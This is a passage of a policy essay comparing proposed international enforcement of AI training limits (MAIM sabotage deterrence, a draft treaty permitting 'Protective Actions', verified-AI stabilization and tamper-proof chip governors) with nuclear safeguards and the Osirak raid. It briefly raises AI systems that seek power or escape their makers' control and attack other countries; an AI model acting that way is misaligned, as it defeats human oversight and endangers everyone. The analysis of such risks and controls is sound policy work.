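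They call the arrangement's stability "ambiguous" because it is hard to predict how well countries can see one another's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long breakout takes. For the arrangement to work, countries must detect a project, decide how to respond and act before it reaches a dangerous capability.

Rivals have a reasonable chance of detecting large training runs on thousands of chips, but they might get no warning if a small amount of further training could make an existing model dangerous. Governments could also be too slow to prepare methods of sabotage, or their leaders might refuse to use them. Barnett and Scher note that destroying a data centre would go far beyond anything in current relations between the United States and China, and that most past sabotage of this sort happened in wartime.

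An AI project has to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, yet open enough for a rival government to watch and disrupt. Companies that improve their security for good reasons could therefore make the threat of sabotage less effective.

Sabotage might also work only a few times, because the target learns from each attack what to fix. Even if the same methods kept working, the attacker would have to succeed every time. An attacker with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt would stop five in a row only 59% of the time. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better hardware and algorithms will make any deterrence regime temporary.

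Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could make the Threat of Sabotage scenario more stable by monitoring each other, dismantling some data centres, or banning data centres from bunkers and submarines. They recognize that a world with all these measures would be close to the negotiated system they prefer. They rate the risk of war as high under Threat of Sabotage and low under a negotiated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, but they rest on the sensible point that a regime of threats has no agreed way to settle a false alarm.

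AI itself could remain dangerous even in a stable standoff. Countries that had promised not to seek dominance might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. *Against racing to AGI* adds that each side would want AI systems that strongly favoured it while policing its rivals, and that this might encourage the systems to seek power. That is plausible, though an open race would probably encourage the same behaviour.

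### How an AI project differs from a reactor

The Osirak reactor was a single building, and Iraq could not buy another. An AI training project has no single target that is as hard to replace. Developers normally save copies of a model's weights during training, so an attacker who destroys the data centre destroys chips but not necessarily the model.

Suppose an attacker destroys the site of a 29-day training run on day 20, and the developer has a recent copy of the weights and another site with half as many chips. The remaining nine days of work would take 18 days there, so the attack would delay the model by about nine days. If the developer had no other site, the delay could last until it replaced the chips. In either case, its researchers would keep what they had learned, as Iraq's did.

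The forms of sabotage that a government could most safely use against AI would probably achieve the least. To cause a longer delay, an attacker would have to disable many data centres or stop the supply of new chips. Barnett and Scher put attacks on chip supply chains near the top of their escalation ladder. An attack on Taiwan's chip factories would damage almost every advanced economy and could draw in both the United States and China.

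Attacks to enforce AI limits could also bring worse retaliation than past strikes on nuclear programs. Israel could bomb Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without risking its own destruction. In 1994 the danger to Seoul helped to deter the United States from bombing North Korea, which had no proven nuclear weapon. China and the United States have far greater means to retaliate than North Korea had then.

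Katzke and Futerman explain why a government might attack anyway. If it thought a rival's superintelligence would end its independence, it might gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. Being able to use cyberattacks or conventional weapons could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response. But the victim might not regard the attack as limited, particularly if the data centres also served its banks and armed forces.

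### A treaty that permits attacks

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also written at MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty that combines consent and force. They offer it as an illustration, describe its numbers as guesses, and acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign it.

The draft bans its parties from training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations at a typical rate. A monitored data centre with 100,000 of them could do it in seven hours if its government expelled the inspectors,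 so enforcing the draft would require a quick response to open defiance.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The Council could amend the treaty without ratification by other parties, which the NPT requires for its own amendments. A smaller country that joined would therefore be accepting future rules written by two other governments.

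If one party suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the violator to give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". Article XII covers these actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware.

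Under Article XII, the acting state must have credible evidence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

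Any party could act under Article XII without the Council's permission. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, and the main remaining check on either would be an attack or sanctions by other states. The treaty would thus contain something very like MAIM. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "this deterrence regime is core to the effectiveness of the agreement". Parties also promise not to answer a measured Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions, and read literally, this promise applies even to the party under attack.

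A country that refused to sign would face many of the same penalties. The parties would refuse to sell it AI chips, and the draft encourages them to share in spying on it. They could take Protective Actions if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The draft counts any unauthorized training above its limits as such an attempt. A country that repeated DeepSeek's 2025 training run for R1 would therefore qualify, although nobody thinks R1 was superintelligent. An attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

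A party to the draft could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions. The NPT did not require anything similar of North Korea, which kept its reactor and plutonium when it left. Even under the draft's rule, a state as determined as North Korea would presumably keep its chips and dare the other parties to act.

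| Question | MAIM | Draft treaty: a party | Draft treaty: a state that never signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | Each rival, for the others | Negotiating states, then the United States and China | The same states, without its consent |
| Who finds a breach? | Rival intelligence services | Inspectors and national intelligence | National intelligence |
| Who acts on it? | Any capable rival | The Council or any party | Any party |
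| Is the enforcer bound too? | Only by fear of sabotage | Yes, though the United States and China can block findings | Yes, by the same training limits |
| Can a party leave? | There is nothing to leave | Yes, after giving up its large chip clusters | It never joined, but the penalties apply |
| What does a holdout face? | Sabotage | Not a holdout; a violator risks losing hardware, sanctions and attack | No chips, sanctions and attack |

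Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents, but add that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it works. Iran's case suggests a serious problem with deciding when to end an attack. Under Article XII of the draft, an attack should end when the coalition verifies that the threat has gone, which normally means letting inspectors into the bombed site. Iran has refused to do this since 2025. The draft also lets the attacker stop when it judges that the threat has passed, but other governments would then have to trust that judgment.

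One option in the commentary, which might avoid bombing, is for the United States and China to install switches in monitored data centres that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. Both would have consented to the means of enforcement as well as the rule. But each would also give its main rival power over hospitals, companies and public services that had come to depend on those chips, and the switches could not shut down any cluster that inspectors had missed.

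### Whether disabling a data centre is a use of force

Bombing a data centre in another country would clearly be a use of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, even if a private company owned it. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening to use force is unlawful if the use of force itself would be. A government that openly relied on MAIM to threaten air strikes could therefore break the law even if it never carried them out.

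The law on cyber sabotage is less clear. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by an international group of lawyers, assesses whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of ordinary weapons. By that test, malicious software that physically wrecked thousands of chips would probably be a use of force. Software that spoiled a training run without damaging the machines might not be, though it could still violate the target country's sovereignty. Governments disagree about such cases. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating a cyber operation without physical effects as a use of force.

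The distinction affects whether the victim may lawfully respond with force. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, which give the victim a right to defend itself by force. A government whose data centre had been bombed would have a strong claim to that right, while one that had lost a month of training to corrupted data probably would not. A lawyer might therefore advise an attacker to choose sabotage over bombing, but a frightened government might respond before getting legal advice.

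The draft treaty relies on self-defence under Article 51, arguing that the speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive" action. A training run is not an armed attack, and disabling one would be preventive force, like the raid on Osirak, unless catastrophe were imminent. The claim would be much stronger if an AI system were about to escape and attack other countries, but the draft would allow action much earlier.

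A government can lawfully invite foreign forces onto its territory, but it is less clear whether signing a treaty still counts as consent years later, if the government then objects to the intervention. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, since it lets the Union intervene in a member state in grave circumstances such as genocide. But the Union's assembly must make that decision collectively, while Article XII would leave it to one government.

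None of this binds a state that never signed, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty creates no obligations for an outsider without its consent. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea still faced sanctions after leaving the NPT, but those sanctions came from the Security Council, whose authority every UN member has accepted. A coalition led by the United States and China would have no such authority of its own. It could ask the Council for it, but would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

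## Which precedent stabilization by verified AI would resemble

A coalition with a verified AI would have no more authority over outsiders than the parties to that draft treaty, but it would have far better means of inspecting them, defending against them or stopping them. For example, twenty states and the leading laboratories might build a verified AI and agree on a limit for training runs. A twenty-first state that never joined, and that owns 100,000 advanced chips, might then start a run above the limit that would take about a month.

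### Four ways to use the system

The coalition could use the system only to strengthen defences. The system would write software for banks, hospitals and power grids, with proofs that whole classes of attack cannot work, and would speed up the search for vaccines. The outsider would finish its training run on schedule, and the coalition would hope that the new model could do little harm.

In a second design, the system inspects the data centres of states that have signed a treaty. It might examine a rival's model and report only whether the model complied. The state outside the treaty has not agreed to inspection, so the system could not inspect its data centres. Members might detect that state's training run by satellite and stop selling it chips, but the run would finish unless the loss of trade persuaded its government to stop.

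In a third design, the parties agree beforehand that their own chips will not run forbidden work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could do this, based on an idea of davidad's. A tamper-proof case holds each AI chip and a second processor, which checks everything entering or leaving the chip and can halt a training run that breaks the rules it carries. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner or a group of states can change the rules. If anyone tampers with the case, a separate circuit erases the chip's secret keys and can also destroy the chip.

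An outsider with ordinary chips could ignore all this. But if it had bought its chips from a member on condition that they carried the device, its run would stop. It would then be in much the same position as India, which stayed out of the NPT but accepted safeguards on particular reactors.

In the fourth design, the system stops the outsider's run. It could break into the data centre and corrupt the model, cut off the electricity, or help plan an air strike.

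The first three designs follow published proposals, and the fourth follows the draft treaty's provisions for non-members. The answers below to the six questions from the nuclear cases are inferences from the designs, not claims by the people who proposed them.

| Question | Defences only | Inspection by treaty | Automatic stop for parties | Stopping holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | No rule for outsiders | The parties | The parties, who approve the chips' rules | The coalition |
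| Who finds a breach? | Nobody needs to | Inspectors, helped by the system | A processor beside each chip | The system and members' spies |
| Who acts on it? | Nobody; each state protects itself | Governments | The same processor | The coalition, through the system |
| Is the enforcer bound too? | There is nothing to enforce | Yes, if inspectors can enter its data centres | Yes, if its chips carry the same device | Only by a specification that it can rewrite |
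| Can a party leave? | There is nothing to leave | Yes, with notice | Yes, but its chips may stop working | The holdout never joined |
| What does a holdout face? | A better-defended world | Lost chip sales | Lost chip sales, or chips with the device | Sabotage or attack |
| Closest nuclear case | None | IAEA safeguards | The automatic return of sanctions on Iran | Osirak |

### The argument that it would resemble safeguards

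A supporter of davidad's plan could argue as follows:

1. The system does only what a published specification allows.
2. The people it affects helped to write the specification.
3. The states it limits have accepted the limit.
4. IAEA safeguards have roughly these features, and the Osirak raid had none of them.
5. So stabilization would resemble safeguards.

The first two premises come roughly from davidad's plan. The others are what a supporter would have to add to reach the conclusion.

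The first premise describes a real difference from Osirak. Any government can read the model safeguards agreement, but Iraq had no document listing which reactors Israel would tolerate. A coalition could publish its specification, though it might want to keep secret how its system finds hidden projects. It could also change the specification later. When the IAEA wanted wider powers in 1997, it had to ask each state to accept the Additional Protocol. To resemble inspections in this respect, the coalition would need the agreement of the states it limits before tightening their limits.

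The second premise is weaker. In a passage Kolly and Segerie reproduce, davidad acknowledged that his plan has to say who would hold strong bargaining positions, and suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. Kolly and Segerie wonder whether the stakeholders would be countries, companies, religions or future generations. The coalition could include the outsider's interests when it calculates a fair bargain, but then other governments would be estimating what the outsider wants.

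However, the comparison with safeguards may hold without the second premise. The United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted the NPT, and most of its members had little influence on the text but are bound by it because they accepted it.

The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is true of the parties in the second and third designs. The first design has no limit to accept. In the fourth, the premise is false because a holdout has by definition not accepted the limit, and better drafting or wider consultation inside the coalition cannot change that.

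### What a proof adds to legitimacy

According to davidad, checking a policy mathematically could rule out hidden misbehaviour entirely, "relative to the formal specification". Such a proof would show that the system will keep to its specification, but not that anyone had the right to impose that specification, for example on another country.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI's built-in rules coerce its users, the main coercers are the people who decided how it would behave, and the AI is only their means. The same seems true between states. If a verified system disabled a foreign data centre, the coalition would be responsible for the attack, just as Israel was responsible when its pilots bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

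The coalition might reply that it had voted on the specification. The paper argues that to show voting solves the problem, a defender of democratic methods must establish that an AI's rules can coerce people, that this coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure can justify it, and that rule by experts cannot. A vote among twenty governments might justify limits on the people of those countries, but not on the people of a twenty-first country, who had no part in it.

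A proof could still make the coalition more accountable. Under a standard definition that Rost uses, those in power are accountable if they must reveal what they do, defend it before a body that can question them, and face consequences if they fail. He rates the IAEA's accountability as strong. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as clever as the engineers who built them, but he doubts that people can properly oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

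Proofs partly answer this doubt, although Rost does not connect the two. A simple program can check a proof that no person could have found, and davidad wanted people to understand the checking program in detail. That would help with the first part of accountability. The coalition would still need a court or council that could hear challenges from outsiders and order the coalition to stop.

A proof might also reassure a holdout about the limits of an attack. A coalition could prove that its system would disable only chips engaged in a forbidden training run, leaving hospitals and banks alone, which would go further than the draft treaty's promises about territory and regime change. Iraq had no comparable assurance when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

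But the holdout would need to know that the coalition was running the system covered by the proof, and that it had no other system that lacked a proof. The coalition would therefore have to open its own data centres to inspectors the holdout trusted. Hardware like Petrie and colleagues' might confirm what a given chip was running, but it could not show that no other chips existed.

### Enforcement without a decision

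Under safeguards, inspectors report what they find and governments decide how to respond. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Security Council until September 2026. In those 15 months, a state with 100,000 chips could have completed about 15 consecutive training runs of a month each.

Automatic enforcement would remove the delay. Petrie and colleagues recommend it for cases where deterrence fails because terrorists don't fear punishment or a powerful state can resist it. A chip can block a program without nine votes in the Security Council and without killing anyone. It also works the same way in an ally's data centre as in an enemy's, whereas the Council has seldom treated allies and enemies alike.

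But governments sometimes have good reasons not to enforce a rule. The breach may be an accident, the evidence may be doubtful, or the response may risk a war. The IAEA's Board may have left "non-compliance" undefined so that it can weigh such considerations.

Mistaken stops would be common if breaches were rare. Suppose the parties run 100,000 large computing jobs a year and ten of them break the rules. If the devices stop every breach but also 0.1% of the lawful jobs, they will stop ten breaches and about 100 lawful jobs, so roughly ten in every eleven stops will be mistakes. Mistakes might be much rarer under a rule based only on counting arithmetic operations, but they could be far more common under a rule against training a model with dangerous abilities, because nobody can yet test for such abilities reliably.

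A mistaken stop does little damage if the job can resume the next day. The parties could therefore let the devices pause work automatically and leave governments to decide whether to lift the pause or destroy the chips. Enforcement would continue while governments argued over that decision, as with the automatic return of UN sanctions under the 2015 Iran deal.

Automatic enforcement would not make inspectors unnecessary either. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want an international body to watch the factories that make the devices and to test a random sample, perhaps one in a thousand. The chance that the sample includes at least one of *n* sabotaged devices is

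1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

The chance that the sample includes at least one sabotaged device is about 63% if there are 1,000 of them, and more than 99.9% if there are 10,000. A government that wanted to train a large model in secret would probably be caught. But Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and the sample would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that device. They assume that governments would deter detectable cheating by retaliating, so a party that openly removed the devices would face the same slow, political process as Iran.

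The third design also makes it harder for a state to withdraw. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device might have to install an update every three months or disable its chip. If the other parties controlled the updates, a state that withdrew could lose the use of its chips within three months. Scher and colleagues recommend considering a licensing system like this because it would discourage withdrawal.

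### The argument that it would resemble Osirak

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of stabilization:

1. The acute risk period ends only when something reliably prevents a catastrophe from any actor's AI.
2. At least one capable state will refuse the limit.
3. Defences and persuasion will not reliably prevent that state's project from causing a catastrophe.
4. So the coalition must stop the project to end the acute risk period.
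5. To stop it without consent or outside authority is to coerce that state in the way Israel coerced Iraq.

The first premise is a definition. Scher and colleagues argue for something close to the third and fourth, and Aarne and Petrie agree that most policy goals require some assurance that all relevant parties are following the rules. The second and fifth premises are additions that connect their arguments to the nuclear precedent.

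**Will a capable state stay out?** Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. They also estimate that if only those two countries stopped, the next most advanced developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So there would be few capable holdouts at first.

The number would grow if better algorithms kept reducing the computation needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a state with only 1% of the necessary computation would have enough in a little over four years without buying another chip. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed out of the NPT for more than fifty years, so it would be surprising if every government that became capable over several decades agreed to the limit.

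A holdout may also be a firm, and then the argument often fails. If the firm's government has joined, that government can send the police, which is ordinary law enforcement as long as it follows its own laws.

The NPT survived even though three states never joined and one left. India's first nuclear test in 1974 alarmed Pakistan but did little to endanger Brazil or Sweden, which still benefited from their own neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons. When the treaty failed to keep a state from getting a bomb, deterrence limited the damage, because a bomb does nothing until a government decides to use it, and that government has to fear retaliation.

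An AI that escaped its makers' control might endanger every country, and nobody could deter it by threatening the government that built it. If one holdout's project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the other states face that risk even if they all comply. An AI limit could therefore fail with far fewer holdouts than the NPT has withstood.

Still, not every breach would be disastrous. DeepSeek's R1 exceeded the draft treaty's limit and has not caused a disaster. A coalition could tolerate a state that trained a somewhat larger model than the limit allows, much as NPT members have tolerated India's nuclear weapons. But nobody knows how far above the limit the danger begins, so a cautious coalition will want to stop even harmless runs.

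If defences made any holdout's AI harmless, the acute risk period would end without anyone having to stop the holdouts. Scher and colleagues consider this very unlikely. They think AI will probably help to create at least one weapon that is cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defences would eventually work, attacks might come before they are ready. People could one day secure every important computer, for instance, but AI systems may learn to break into them before that work is finished.

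The second point is stronger than the first. Scher and colleagues support their prediction of an unstoppable weapon mainly with examples, and they do not consider a world where the defenders already have a powerful verified AI. Such a system might detect a new disease in days and design a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to billions of others. A proof also takes time, and the holdout would go ahead without waiting for one.

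A coalition that only wanted to protect itself could still provoke an attack if its defences were very strong. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a similar fear about AI. Rivals may worry that one country's sole possession of powerful AI would undo nuclear deterrence and threaten their survival, and they might start a war to prevent it.

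Davidad's standard of proof might determine whether the system leaves a holdout alone, although he does not discuss this. His system may follow a policy only if the risk of harm is at most ε under every probability distribution in its world model. In an early phase, only harm from the system's own actions would count, but later harm from any source would.

Let *h* be the highest risk, under any of those distributions, that the holdout's project causes a catastrophe if the system leaves it alone. Let *w* be the highest risk that stopping the project causes one, for example by starting a war. If there are no other risks, the possible results are:

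| | *w* is at most ε | *w* is greater than ε |
|---|---|---|
| ***h* is at most ε** | The system may do either | The system must leave the project alone |
| ***h* is greater than ε** | The system must stop the project | No policy passes |

If ε is 1%, *h* is 10% and *w* is 0.5%, only a policy of stopping the project passes. The coalition would then have chosen the fourth design by choosing ε, perhaps without noticing. But a world model that allows for worst cases will probably also include a serious chance of war. If ε is low, then most likely no policy will pass and the coalition will be unable to deploy the system.

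Davidad, however, suggests defining harm as the crossing of boundaries, and Kolly and Segerie also mention respect for the boundaries of existing entities as one way to restrain the system. Breaking into a foreign data centre would seem to cross such a boundary, so the specification would forbid it unless the stakeholders wrote an exception. That exception would be a political decision to coerce holdouts. No proof could justify it, because any proof would start from a specification that already included it.

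Stopping a holdout with verified AI might be much less violent than the Osirak raid, which killed at least eleven people. A verified system might ruin a training run without hurting anyone. Israel also kept its own reactor closed to inspectors, whereas a coalition could hold its own members to the limit it enforced. But its members would still have the verified system, just as the five nuclear-weapon states kept their bombs.

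The coalition's position would be worse than Israel's in one respect. Israel could say that it doubted Iraq's promise not to build a bomb, but the twenty-first state has promised nothing. The two cases are alike in the most important respects, because in both the attacker writes the rule, decides whether it has been broken and carries out the punishment.

Spreading the decision over many states would not change this. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) imagines an "AI immune system", a network of devices that physically shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. He thinks a pivotal process, in which many states and companies build and install parts of the system, would be safer and more practical than having one institution impose it on the world.

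In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, asks what violence Critch expects to use against countries that refuse to have their computers monitored. Another commenter asks whether a system based in the United States would fire on Russia or China if it thought the rogue AI was there. Critch's distinction depends on how many actors bring about the change. It does not address whether the people affected have agreed to it, and to them an attack by fifty states may look worse than an attack by one.

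Stabilization would therefore resemble nuclear safeguards for the states that joined, and the Osirak strike for a capable holdout that the coalition decided to stop. Davidad's plan could avoid a similar strike only if defences proved good enough or every capable state joined, and neither seems likely enough to plan on.

### Authority, earlier consent and necessity

A coalition that expected to stop holdouts could try to find a better justification than Israel had.

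The enforcer of an AI training limit could ask the UN Security Council for authority. In 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of terrorists' hands. If the Council adopted a training limit in the same way and authorized force against violators, stopping a holdout would be lawful, and would resemble the disarmament of Iraq after 1991 more than Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Council would still be coercing the holdout, but the holdout had accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN.

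This works only against countries that have neither a veto nor a protector with one. The states most able to train dangerous models are also the most likely to have one or the other. The Council could avoid a later veto by authorizing action in advance against anyone who crossed the limit, but its permanent members would have to give up the power to shield themselves and their allies. The Soviet Union refused to do that when Baruch asked for it.

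Earlier consent is a better answer for states that joined and later changed their minds, though it offers no justification in the case of a state that never signed. Suppose the twenty-first state had signed the treaty, accepted the devices, benefited from everyone else's restraint for ten years and then withdrawn to start its run. The coalition would have a much stronger complaint against it than if it had never signed. But the people who now live under its government may not have chosen the limit, and they may have good reasons to want it changed. If each party had to renew its consent every few years, the consent would mean more, but the coalition could rely on it less.

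The last possible justification is necessity. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out when a state may break an obligation for this reason. The action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the danger. Necessity also cannot excuse an act of aggression, so it would be of little use to a coalition that bombed a data centre, though it might help one that only corrupted a training run.

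In 1997 the International Court of Justice said that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. It rejected Hungary's environmental case for abandoning a dam project because the dangers were too uncertain. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, which is a terrible risk but far from a certain one. The coalition would also have to explain why its own laboratories, which had done more than anyone to advance AI, had not contributed to the danger.

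Many people would care little about these rules if a holdout were days away from building an AI that would probably kill everyone. They might be right, and a coalition with good evidence of such a danger would have a far better moral case than Israel had in 1981. But the danger would help justify the attack without making it any more like an inspection. This justification would also apply only in an emergency that outsiders could recognize, whereas the coalition would want to act much earlier, during a month-long training run, when nobody knew what the model could do.

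## How constrained states and firms would see it

A rival might regard a coalition's verified AI as a weapon even if the coalition held its own members to the limit, published its specification and admitted inspectors to its data centres. How others see the scheme depends on its rules, but also on what they stand to lose, what the enforcer has done to them before, and what they expect it to do next.

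No government has yet had to react to a verified AI of the kind davidad described, so any claim about how one would react is a prediction. But governments and companies have reacted to nuclear safeguards for more than fifty years, and to limits on AI chips since 2022. Their public statements are evidence of what they objected to, though a government that complains of unfairness may mainly want nuclear weapons or access to a market.

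### India, Brazil and an unequal bargain

India has refused to join the NPT since 1968 on the grounds that the treaty divides the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", according to the Stimson Center's *India and NPT after 50 years* (2018). Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament that the treaty did not fully conform to a 1965 UN resolution, which asked for an acceptable balance between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Foreign minister Pranab Mukherjee repeated her objection in a 1995 statement to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, six days after NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely.

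India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in an American journal article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He complained that the nuclear-weapon states showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament.

The charge that the treaty discriminates is accurate, but it doesn't fully explain what India did. Singh also wrote that India was caught between two nuclear powers, Pakistan and a rising China, and asked why deterrence would not work for India if it worked for the West. A government that cared only about equality would have wanted everyone to disarm, but India also wanted a deterrent. In 2008 it accepted an exception in its favour, when the United States and other suppliers agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology while it kept its bombs.

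Brazil's case shows more about how states see inspections, because Brazil joined the NPT, renounced nuclear weapons in its constitution, and still declines the Additional Protocol. In a statement to the 2026 NPT review conference, Brazil (2026) insisted that Additional Protocols are voluntary and that nobody may make them a condition for using treaty rights. It pointed out that IAEA inspectors in Brazil already work alongside those of ABACC, an agency Brazil and Argentina founded in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

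Portugal took the opposite view and asked the conference to recognize a comprehensive agreement plus an Additional Protocol as the modern standard. States such as Brazil worry that such a standard will become a duty they never accepted. At a 2024 preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations record, a group of states warned that the IAEA would damage its credibility if it tried to turn voluntary measures into legal obligations.

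Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy says the country will not accept additions to the NPT that tighten the treaty's restrictions, such as the Additional Protocol, until the nuclear-weapon states make progress in giving up their own weapons. Egypt also declines the protocol while Israel stays outside the treaty. These are the clearest cases in which resentment of an unequal bargain has reduced inspectors' access.

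But Brazil also has technology to protect. It enriches uranium, and since 2022 it has been negotiating special procedures that would let the IAEA check the fuel of a planned nuclear-powered submarine without learning sensitive details of the vessel. It might have declined the Additional Protocol for that reason alone.

### The complaint about disarmament

Many members that have accepted every inspection the IAEA asked for share Brazil's complaint about the lack of disarmament under Article VI. Indonesia made the case at the 2026 conference on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. The movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) warned that the long failure to disarm was straining the "grand bargain" behind the treaty, and rejected the idea that the treaty's 1995 extension lets the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals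 indefinitely.

The group asked for something like safeguards on the five's side of the bargain. The five would report the number, type and status of their warheads, their delivery vehicles, and their stocks of weapons material, using comparable categories so that other members could question them. They would also accept deadlines for reductions. Brazil called such reporting a condition for trust and described the problem as a "deficit of implementation", since the commitments already exist.

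The nuclear-weapon states can answer that the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figure, repeated in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). But most of that reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow that no longer bind them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

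Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that it was "simply wrong" to assume others would keep their promises regardless, as quoted in UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). Her warning is partly a prediction, since hardly any state has so far broken its safeguards agreement over Article VI. Governments that resent the bargain have mostly refused new duties while still meeting their old ones.

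A coalition with a verified AI might promise to share the system, or retire it, once the acute risk period was over. If the promise had no deadline, other governments could make the same complaint they make about Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets no deadline for nuclear disarmament.

### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, went through four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). He never put the last one to the members because he could see they would not agree.

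An important reason the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference failed to reach agreement was paragraph 15 of the draft, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping this language. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded sites. In the closing speeches, the United States called Iran a "prolific treaty violator", and Iran accused the United States of trying to legitimize "unlawful attacks", according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

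Observers disagree about what the failure of the 11th NPT Review Conference shows about the treaty. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) sees a deadlock over one regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks about disarmament. It notes that Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, whereas several countries were ready to do so this time.

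The drafts support Chatham House's view. Geo News reported that by the last day negotiators had removed the finding that Iran was in non-compliance, the concern about North Korea's weapons, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. A text without the Iran paragraph might have passed, but only because it left out so much of what members disagreed about. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still finds divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

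The failure changed nobody's legal duties, and delegates kept expressing support for the treaty. But it shows that members can see the same inspections differently. The United States objected to Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement, while Iran objected that two nuclear-armed states had bombed sites open to inspectors. Brazil, which does not dispute Israel's right to be safe from an Iranian bomb, warned that verification would suffer if governments began to treat safeguarded plants as legitimate targets. The next conference is due in 2031.

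### China and the H20 chip

China's response to US chip controls is the best evidence of how a major power reacts to foreign limits on AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which had no part in making the rule. China complained to the World Trade Organization two months later. It also put more money into its own chip industry and restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need.

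Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within the American limits. In April 2025 the US government barred Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence, and in July it reversed that decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim of the reversal was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

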